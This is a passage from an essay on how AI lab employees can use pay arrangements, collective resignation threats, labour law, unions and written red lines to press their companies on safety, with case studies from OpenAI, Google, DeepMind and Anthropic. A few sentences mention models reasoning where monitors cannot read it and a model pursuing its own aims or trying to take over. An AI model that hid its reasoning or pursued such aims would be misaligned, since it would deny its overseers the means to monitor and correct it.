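A company could pay its staff in cash instead of shares. They would then have no direct interest in the share price and no unvested shares to lose, though they might still fear losing their salaries. Carlsmith was unsure what rule would be best. A company could pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay equal to that of other researchers. If safety researchers felt obliged to refuse shares and companies did not replace them with cash, safety work would pay much less than capabilities work. Carlsmith worried that this would drive away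 good researchers who care about both safety and money. Equal pay in cash therefore looks better, but an employee cannot arrange it on her own, and companies have little reason to offer it because shares help them keep staff.

An employee can pledge her shares to charity. One Anthropic employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of his. By his account, the company gives relatively early employees three shares for each one they pledge, on up to 50% of their shares, and gives later employees one share for each one they pledge, on up to 25%. Canelakes found the same ratios in documents filed with the listing, and reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part.

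A binding pledge reduces the employee's personal interest in the share price, but a donation match can increase her total interest in it if she also cares about the money going to charity. Suppose, with invented figures, that she owns shares worth $10 million and pledges half of them with a three-for-one match. Charities will receive $20 million, and she will keep $5 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, she loses $0.5 million and the charities lose $2 million. If she cares about a dollar given to charity as much as a dollar of her own, the pledge has raised the loss that matters to her from $1 million to $2.5 million.

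A pledge to donate can counter greed, but it does little to counter an altruist's wish to have more to give. Critics also point out that the money will do no good if a catastrophe comes before anyone spends it. The founders' pledges are weaker still. Canelakes found that the company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

An employee who lives on a small part of her salary and saves the rest can resign without first finding an equally well-paid job. Carlsmith planned to keep his financial commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. Low spending makes it easier to leave, but it does little to help someone who cannot see a reason to.

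For that, she needs people outside the lab who will question her reasoning. She could ask a few advisers with no shares in AI companies to review her decision once or twice a year, within the limits of what she can tell them. The lawsuit experiments suggest she should also write down the strongest case that her own work is harmful before she hears their opinions. She could agree with them in advance on what would lead her to resign. Keeping close friends outside the industry would help too, if they don't all share the same view of it.

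Advisers who want her to leave may have conflicts of interest too, because people outside the labs also depend on salaries and friends. The forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* calls people who expect to influence a lab deluded and urges them to quit, though it says the money and prestige will be hard to give up. One organiser who campaigns for a pause in AI development wrote, in an appeal for donations, that she had given up her job and the comforts of a community she loved. Her sacrifice is some evidence that she is sincere, but it also gives her a strong reason to believe it was worthwhile, and she was asking for money when she described it. A non-profit that campaigns against the labs may also lose donors and friends if its staff begin to defend working there. The sums are usually much smaller than a lab researcher's shares, but if the Anthropic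 employee is right about what influenced him most, that does not make these advisers impartial.

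## Collective and conditional threats to resign

Colleagues can make it harder for an employee to leave a lab, but they can also make her threat to leave much more powerful by joining it. A manager can divide a departing researcher's work among the rest of the team, but if the whole team resigns, nobody remains to do the work or train replacements, and the lab has to hire several scarce specialists at once. In Gehlbach's terms, a large departure lowers *d*, what the leaders have left, so the group can win more than its members could by bargaining one at a time. If the threat works, the lab keeps the employees who worry most about its conduct.

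### Why few people want to go first

An employee who proposes a joint threat has to reveal her view before she knows how many colleagues share it. Managers can hardly punish everyone if most of her colleagues join her, but if only two do, she may have damaged her career for nothing. An employee may also hold back in the hope that others will take the risk for her.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed problems of this kind in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten researchers are considering a public threat to resign. One would make it alone, another would join after one colleague had spoken, a third after two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. Once the first researcher speaks, the second joins, then the third, until all ten have joined.

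If the researcher who needed three colleagues takes out a mortgage and now needs four, only three people speak, because everyone else needs at least four others to speak first. Six of the seven silent researchers are exactly as willing to speak as before. A manager who sees three names may conclude that few people care, although one person's extra caution kept the others silent. The manager could also cause this deliberately by offering the right person a promotion.

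The researchers could avoid the problem with a pledge that binds nobody until a set number of people have signed. If the number is five, each signatory knows that at least four colleagues will act with her if she has to act. That is enough for the three who spoke in the last example and the two who need four colleagues. These five sign, the pledge takes effect, and the other five join one after another. A pledge set at four would fail, because a signatory could count on only three colleagues and only three people would sign. Organisers who choose a low number to reach it sooner may therefore fail, but if they choose ten, a single refusal will keep the pledge from taking effect.

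Someone trustworthy, such as an outside lawyer, has to keep the names on a conditional pledge secret until enough people have signed, or the early signatories are as exposed as they would be acting alone. The pledge also needs a definite demand and a date by which managers must meet it, so that the signatories agree on whether it obliges them to resign. Even then, a court is unlikely to make an employee resign because she promised her colleagues she would. The signatories' leverage also depends on how hard they are to replace, so five people who keep the main training run going may have more than fifty who don't.

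### OpenAI in November 2023

The largest joint threat to resign at a frontier lab succeeded within days. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Tuesday 21 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. That night the company announced an agreement for him to return under a mostly new board.

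The threat was credible because Microsoft had said it would hire anyone who left. It already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so the employees could have resumed much of the same work there. They said they would leave imminently, and they wanted one outcome, which the board could grant within hours. Senior managers had signed too, so an ordinary employee had little reason to fear being punished by management. Most employees also had money at stake, since investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed.

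The OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023 were demanding Altman's return as chief executive, not a safety measure. They defeated a board set up to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits, although the board had not publicly tied Altman's removal to any particular danger. A group demanding that a lab stop a training run would lack most of their advantages. Its members would have no obvious employer to move to together, they would probably reduce the value of their own shares if they succeeded, and their senior managers would be more likely to oppose them than to sign. The 2023 threat shows how much leverage a lab's staff can have, but it is weak evidence that they could use it for safety. Nobody found out how many of the 700 would have left.

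### Project Maven and later protests

Google's employees won a concession in 2018 without threatening to resign collectively. They objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse drone footage. According to Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, they circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees' demand was as definite as the one at OpenAI, and meeting it cost very little for a company of Google's size.

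The victory did not end the programme. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir took over the contract, and that the Pentagon later used Maven to run Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The campaign succeeded for employees who only wanted to stop contributing to drone warfare, but the result was much less clear for those who wanted to reduce it.

Google became less accommodating afterwards. In 2024 it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Early in 2026, according to Lovely, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. The Pentagon deals still went ahead. These defeats suggest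 that executives had learned that signing a letter commits employees to little, though the contracts may also have become more valuable to the companies.

### Pacing the Frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) had wider support than any of these protests and contained no threat. One early copy listed 1,171 signatories, and by September there were more than 1,300. They asked only for US government support in developing ways to pace AI.

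Many of the signatories ran the companies. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found disagreements among the signatories in their published comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

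John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when people know it and know that the others know it too. An employee whose threshold was four allies could now see more than a thousand names. But those people had signed a mild request that some of their own bosses supported, and far fewer might join a strike.

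The companies' endorsements were cautious too. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement and that Meta declined to comment. Altman said in a podcast the same day that companies might have to slow down so that society could adapt. He was responding at least partly to the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the break-in had already led OpenAI to pause some training.

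On 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, as Nolan reported. The signatories had not said what they would do if that happened.

### Alexander's case for organising

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The labs have the same problem as the ten researchers, since each lab might slow down if enough of the others did. In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, that employees could help solve this problem by organising.

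Alexander thought employees could organise without an officially recognised union. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting interested employees, and he suggested that a few colleagues could start something as small as a research council. His main argument was that leading researchers are scarce, so if a dozen of them threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate regardless of what the law requires.

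He suggested that such groups could demand figures on how computing power is divided between teams, the information needed to measure recursive self-improvement, or a deadline for letting in the independent evaluators the company promised in September. He thought this could help executives who meant to keep their promises, because outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promises if its employees will object when it breaks them.

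His boldest proposal was for deals between the staff of rival labs. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to build a looped transformer, which passes its work repeatedly through the same layers and so does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. The researchers object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The researchers then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will race ahead.

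Alexander acknowledged that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. He hoped the deal would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt, or give governments a starting point for an international agreement. For the deal to work, each group also has to know what its own company is building and be free to tell the other, but labs keep their unreleased designs secret. OpenAI's researchers might be relying on a strike by people who do not know that their own company is building the model.

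### What American labour law protects

Alexander is right that employees do not need a union to have legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" in which employees act together over their working conditions. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the Act to seven men without a union who had walked out of a freezing machine shop.

But the Act excludes supervisors, which Alexander did not mention. It defines them as people who use independent judgement to exercise powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing others on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. A lab may therefore be legally free to fire its most valuable senior researchers for joining.

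Alexander argued that many safety demands are also about working conditions, such as the size of a safety team or protection for whistleblowers. Automating research threatens researchers' own jobs, so he thought even colleagues without safety fears might support a campaign about it. These examples are plausible, but a demand to stop a training run because it endangers the public is much harder to fit under the Act. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents, not the staff. Alexander conceded that the end of the world would probably not count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone else equally.

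Alexander was correct that a company cannot fire employees merely for striking over working conditions but can hire permanent replacements. He was wrong that the company could then fire the strikers, who are generally entitled to return as suitable jobs become vacant. If employees strike over something else, the company can fire them. Employees who jointly refuse one task while doing the rest of their work, as in his looped-transformer example, are usually conducting a partial strike, which the National Labor Relations Act does not protect even when the dispute is about working conditions. Stopping work entirely would put them in a stronger legal position.

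Antitrust law gives agreements between groups of workers more leeway than agreements between companies. This exemption depends on the workers pursuing their own interests as workers without combining with businesses. Alexander recognised that the exemption could disappear if Altman and Amodei had quietly encouraged the deal. It also weakens as workers move from bargaining over conditions to agreeing on what companies may build. Alexander expected any penalties to be mild and any court case to last longer than the development of AGI. His view of the penalties seems optimistic, since private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

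The legal outcome might be mixed, as it was for a boycott by American dockworkers. In 1980 their union refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held that the dispute fell under a law that sharply limits federal judges' power to order strikers back to work, but that the boycott was illegal because it hurt companies not involved in the dispute. An organised group at OpenAI that went on strike to pressure Anthropic could break the same rule.

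Alexander responds to most of these problems by arguing that a company would hesitate to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable people in front of the national press. This argument is good for a large group of leading researchers but much weaker for three members of a safety team.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). A week later, the three published their own account and a letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

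Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally before a security guard walked him out. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express reported that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

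In its denial of 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it gave no details, citing its usual practice on individual employees. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Alexander believed, without offering proof, that the accusations were probably false and that OpenAI, angry about a leak concerning looped transformers, had punished people who happened to be near the leak.

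The dismissals may discourage joint action even if OpenAI's account is true. The three researchers feared that colleagues had become less willing to speak openly, and employees who think they could be dismissed next will want more people to join them before they sign anything. Balesni's work also involved the kind of contact between labs that Alexander's deals would require. His side says this contact was part of his job, but employees who negotiated a strike with a competitor's staff could not claim that it was part of theirs.

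Alexander thought a union would have made OpenAI more careful. A recognised union, unlike an informal council, could negotiate a contract that allows dismissal only for good cause. Without such a contract, most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal.

### Unions at DeepMind and elsewhere

Employees at Google DeepMind's London office have gone further towards a union, though they were more worried about military contracts than extinction. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. According to the CWU, 98% supported the request in a vote of its members at DeepMind, but this does not show how many of their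 colleagues agreed. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body.

By December, the office was preparing for a formal vote. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that a majority would give the union the right to negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers want a contract that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, so that nobody has to refuse alone. Management argues that the union may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. This is a serious legal argument, because the standard British procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to discuss more. Winning the vote might therefore not give employees the right to refuse military work.

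Sofia Liguori helped organise the union drive before she resigned in October. In a Democracy Now! interview quoted in HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she said staff should have gone on strike that year. Her resignation seems to have strengthened the position of the employees who stayed. When she left, she published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life, and the company is now looking to amend the clause. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers more careful with the organisers.

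Other campaigns are about ordinary workplace complaints. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. Another British union, Prospect, has won access to about 7,000 Google employees, but the agreement excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. In the United States, only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. These campaigns could give employees practice in acting together, but those who join to protect their privacy have not agreed to strike for slower AI development.

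### Whether to act before the leverage disappears

Alexander urged employees to organise soon because recursive self-improvement could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027. Lovely similarly argued that researchers are among the most powerful people in the industry but are working to make themselves replaceable. If AI can do their work, a strike does the company little harm.

This argument seems right about the direction of change. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The timing is much less certain, and employees' leverage may decline unevenly. While companies still need people to choose experiments and check the AI's work, the few who do this well could become harder to replace, even as their colleagues become easier to replace. A strike by those few might then be more effective than one by hundreds today. But they would probably be senior people who hold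 a lot of shares and, as supervisors, have no legal protection for striking in the United States.

The belief that time is running out can also lead organisers to make a threat before they have enough support. Suppose managers see a 20% chance that a reckless training run would drive away a group whose loss would cost the company $5 billion. Accepting a delay then makes financial sense if it costs up to $1 billion. If organisers announce a threat and only a dozen people sign, the managers may lower their estimate to 2%. A delay is then worth at most $100 million to them, so the employees have lost most of their influence even though none of them has changed her mind.

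If managers let the deadline pass, the signatories must either leave, perhaps taking much of the safety team with them, or stay and lose their credibility. A secret pledge with a minimum number of signatures reduces this risk, because a failed attempt can stay secret. Organisers could also start by asking for a date for something the company has already promised, such as OpenAI's plan to admit outside assessors.

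## Setting conditions for leaving in advance, and choosing when to go

An employee who isn't ready to make demands with colleagues can still set red lines for herself, which are conditions under which she has decided in advance to resign or refuse some of the work. She will probably judge what justifies either step better beforehand than during a dispute, when she may be tired, fond of her team and a month away from receiving more shares.

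The main reason to write the condition down is that standards can slip gradually. Suppose a lab tests its models for ten weeks before release, then cuts the testing by a week for each new model. An employee who would object to losing three weeks at once compares each testing period only with the previous one and accepts the small change. After six cuts the lab tests for only four weeks, and she has never objected. If she had decided on her first day to act when testing fell below seven weeks, the fourth cut would have met her condition.

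Chris Painter of METR had a similar worry about companies. When Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds in February 2026, he told TIME that the change might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and thought this likely.

A condition that only the employee knows about is easy to reinterpret. She may decide that a faster method makes up for the lost weeks. She may be right, but if someone outside the company has a copy of what she wrote, she will at least have to defend that judgment to them. Some people suggest also setting yellow lines, which would commit her to seriously reconsidering her job but not to leaving.

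### A vague line and a usable one

A usable red line needs an event she can observe, an action she will take, a date for reviewing the condition, and a witness.

"I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" names an action, but it has no observable event, review date or witness. A company rarely stops all at once, and on any given day she can point to a colleague who still cares or a test that still runs. A usable version might be:

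> If the company uses a new model for its own research before finishing the safety tests on the attached list, I will ask for the reason in writing within a week. If the model is still in use thirty days later and the tests are still unfinished, I will resign. I will review this with Maria on 1 March and 1 September.

Two people with the same facts would probably agree on whether the condition had been met. The employee attaches the list because, without it, her condition would no longer refer to anything if the company changed its tests. The thirty days give managers time to correct a mistake. Maria, who works outside the industry, needs to know only that the condition has been met, not which model is involved. If even the wording of the condition would reveal something confidential, the employee's own lawyer would be a better witness.

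The researcher who left METR for OpenAI came close to this standard when he publicly gave his team four to six months to publish something meaningful. Anyone can check whether the team publishes by then, though he has some room to interpret "meaningful".

### The case against fixed lines

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company should have in place before its models become more dangerous. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's policy. When Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview what model capabilities should make Anthropic halt development, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that no capability threshold would settle the question.

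He would look first at the safeguards and the evidence about the model's aims. If there was a strong case that the model was not trying to take over and would do more good than harm, he would see no good reason to stop, however capable it was. If it could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it aimed to, he would stop and do safety research instead. Between these cases, where the model's aims are unknown, his decision would depend on what a pause would achieve. It might persuade governments to act or other companies to stop, or they might dismiss it and carry on.

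Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, drew two further objections from his experience at Anthropic. One is that there may be no clear point at which a model becomes dangerous. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger protections because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make certain weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An employee who had promised to resign once the models could help someone build a biological weapon would have spent those months unsure whether to go.

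His other objection is that a heavy penalty for reaching a conclusion discourages people from reaching it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced a long pause or nearly impossible security requirements if it had declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. He thought this distorted its assessment of risk. A personal red line can distort an employee's judgment in the same way. If she must give up her job when the company skips a test, she has a reason to decide that the test was only postponed. A witness reduces this problem but can't remove it, because she chooses what to tell the witness.

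Karnofsky thinks a company should sometimes pause even if its competitors do not, and he has a private document describing the circumstances in which it should. He has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. He may use the document to guide his own decisions, but other people cannot hold him to conditions they have not seen. He also has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to one of its founders. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and strongly criticised Anthropic's change of policy, accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent about how firm such commitments were.

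Joe Carlsmith's conditions for leaving Anthropic concern his own work, not the models. The most definite is the loss of his freedom to write. He expected that if he left, the most likely reason would be that he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He can notice either change better than anyone else can, without relying on a disputed test result. But he did not promise to leave if he lost his freedom to write, and he could lose it slowly. He could make the loss easier to notice by listing the essays he plans to write and checking a year later which ones he has dropped and why.

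Karnofsky's objections apply less strongly to an employee than to a company. A company that pauses may hand the lead to a more reckless competitor, so it has to consider what everyone else will do. One employee's departure rarely has that effect, and she may leave for reasons that do not depend on changing the industry, such as refusing to take part in something she thinks is wrong. Other people also rely on a company's public promise when they decide where to work or what laws to support. An employee can revise a private condition without letting anyone down, but because nobody will complain if she does, she needs the witness more than a company would.

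An employee can keep some flexibility by committing to leave when her condition for leaving is met, unless she can convince her witness that staying is better. She can then drop a condition that turns out to be foolish, but she can't ignore it merely because she would rather stay.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pause development of larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the relevant level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on a British government proposal, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment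 not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The pledge had exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace a clause that at first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to apply whenever a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That October, according to its own change log, the company also lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one set three days late. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. An employee could have found each change reasonable and still been surprised by how much the commitments had changed overall.

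On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. It kept its existing protections but turned many of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised Risk Reports on the danger from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they were dangerous, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available.
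- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and were slow to act on safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. Williams and Freund largely accepted this reasoning and thought it better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise the company would not honour. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Employees cannot hold the company to this statement, because it complies with it whether or not it pauses.

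The effect of a personal red line tied to the pledge would have depended on its wording. Suppose an employee had written, "I will leave if Anthropic releases a model without the safeguards its policy requires." The February change would not have triggered this, and Anthropic could then have released a model without the stricter safeguards while still complying with its policy. If she had instead written, "I will leave if Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause," the change would have required her to resign that day or explain to her witness why she was staying.

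A red line tied to one of the company's thresholds could have disappeared in the same way. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anyone who uses a company's definition in a red line should therefore copy out the definition.

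Several employees discussed the change in public exchanges that Mowshowitz collected. Sam Bowman defended it as an attempt to find the most useful commitments in a worse political environment than the company had expected, which he called sad. Drake Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy but thought the new one was a substantial improvement. He said that many employees, including him, had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

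In 2023, Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the policy changed, he replied that he had been describing what the conditions were and had not claimed that they would never change. He thought people should now expect less from such policies, because their value had depended on governments turning them into law. Habryka objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment.

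These employees defended the decision or regretted how they had described the old policy, but did not present the change as a reason to leave. Shaya Zarkesh, who left six months later, included it among the changes in strategy that troubled him. One critic said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. A recruit who joins because of a promise can provide such an example by recording that reason when she joins.

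She might also have had a chance to act before the announcement. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of such a change from January 2025, and many could see near-final drafts for at least three months before the announcement. That was the time to tell managers she would leave if the company dropped the pledge, because they could still have kept it.

The new policy gives employees a different event to watch for. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and staff with ordinary clearance can read it without redactions. Its board and outside trustees must approve the report if the company goes ahead partly because it thinks its model adds little to the danger that competitors already pose. An employee could decide to leave if that happens with a model whose overall risk the company itself calls high. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic still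 largely judges its own work, so this condition depends on its willingness to report an unwelcome conclusion.

### Leaving now or keeping the option

An employee who waits can still leave later, and by then she may know more, have a more senior job, or be present for an important decision. But she may also get used to things that once alarmed her, become easier to replace as AI takes over more research, or find that the event she was waiting for has already happened.

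Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that her lab will handle its next model responsibly. If it does, staying is worth 6 points and leaving now is worth 0. If it doesn't, staying is worth −10 and leaving now is worth 4, because her warning would help. On average, leaving now is worth 2 points and staying whatever happens is worth −2.

Her third choice is to wait six months, find out how the lab behaves, and leave only if it is reckless. By then her departure would be worth 3 points, not 4, because she would have helped with the model in the meantime. If she is certain to follow through, waiting is worth 4.5 points, more than twice as much as leaving now. But suppose that, if the lab proves reckless, there is a probability *f* that she stays anyway. Waiting is then worth

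4.5 − 6.5*f*

This is more than 2 only if *f* is below about 38%. Besides weak will, the chance of failure includes the possibility that her managers move her to another project, so that she never learns what happened, or that the damage comes before the six months are over.

If a promotion would double the value of a later resignation to 6 points, waiting is better if *f* is below 50%. If she would instead have lost her leverage by then, so that resigning later would achieve nothing, waiting is better only if *f* is below 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why red lines and timing should be considered together. Waiting is valuable only if she will act on what she learns, and a written, witnessed condition for leaving makes her more likely to act.

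She should also be able to say what she expects to learn and by when. If she will know no more in six months than she does today, she is simply staying, which is the worst of the three choices in this example.

### Preparing to resign

An employee should get legal advice before she makes a formal complaint or talks to a journalist. A common mistake is to complain internally and then, when nothing changes, secretly pass information to outsiders, because the company can easily guess who did it. Some companies also check who opened a leaked document unusually often. Even someone who plans to resign openly could be suspected of a leak she had nothing to do with.

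Psst, a non-profit, offers confidential legal advice to technology workers who are thinking of resigning or exposing wrongdoing. An employee should contact it from a personal device with no company software. A lawyer can tell her which disclosures the law protects, what her employment contract will still forbid after she leaves, and whether a departure agreement would restrict her further. She shouldn't take documents home before getting that advice.

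Internal procedures may be worth trying too. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and a channel for employees to report suspected breaches of its scaling policy. In 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But the company has reduced what it firmly promises, so it can now do more that worries an employee without breaching anything.

An employee may get more from a private conditional resignation than from resigning outright. She tells a manager what she wants changed and by what date, and says she will leave otherwise. Managers can give way more easily when nobody outside is watching. The demand has to be something the manager has the authority to grant, and she has to be ready to leave the same day, since the company may respond by cutting off her access or dismissing her. If she doesn't mean it, she will weaken her own later objections and perhaps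 those of colleagues.

If she leaves, she needs a public reason that she can explain to a stranger without revealing secrets. She could say what the company did or plans to do, why she would not take part, and what she wants to happen next. Jacob Coxon's critics complained that he gave too few specifics, so she should decide with her lawyer beforehand which details she is free to disclose.

Press coverage also takes preparation. Newspapers need time to check a story and prefer one that nobody else has, so if an employee announces her resignation on impulse, reporters may have little reason to write about it a day later. One participant in the online debate about Coxon inferred from how newspapers work that Coxon had found a journalist first and timed his post to the article. Psst can introduce people to advisers who know how the press works.

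### Leaving quietly or publicly

Leaving quietly protects friendships and makes it easier to return to the industry or advise former colleagues. It may be the right choice for an employee who is leaving mainly to do better work elsewhere, or whose evidence is too confidential to describe. But outsiders learn nothing, and the company can explain her absence however it likes. She can make that harder inside the company by telling colleagues and senior managers exactly why she is going.

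An employee who leaves publicly can inform outsiders and encourage colleagues who agree with her. But a public departure also exposes her to scrutiny, may close off jobs, and is almost impossible to take back. If she leaves quietly, she can still speak out later, just as an employee who stays can still leave later, but in both cases the danger is that she never will.

Zarkesh took this middle course when he waited until November to publish his letter. He could not have written the same letter on his last day, because he had not yet talked with people at other companies. He was criticising how people at Anthropic thought, which was unlikely to change much in three months. A researcher who wants to warn the public about a model her company is about to release would have to speak much sooner.
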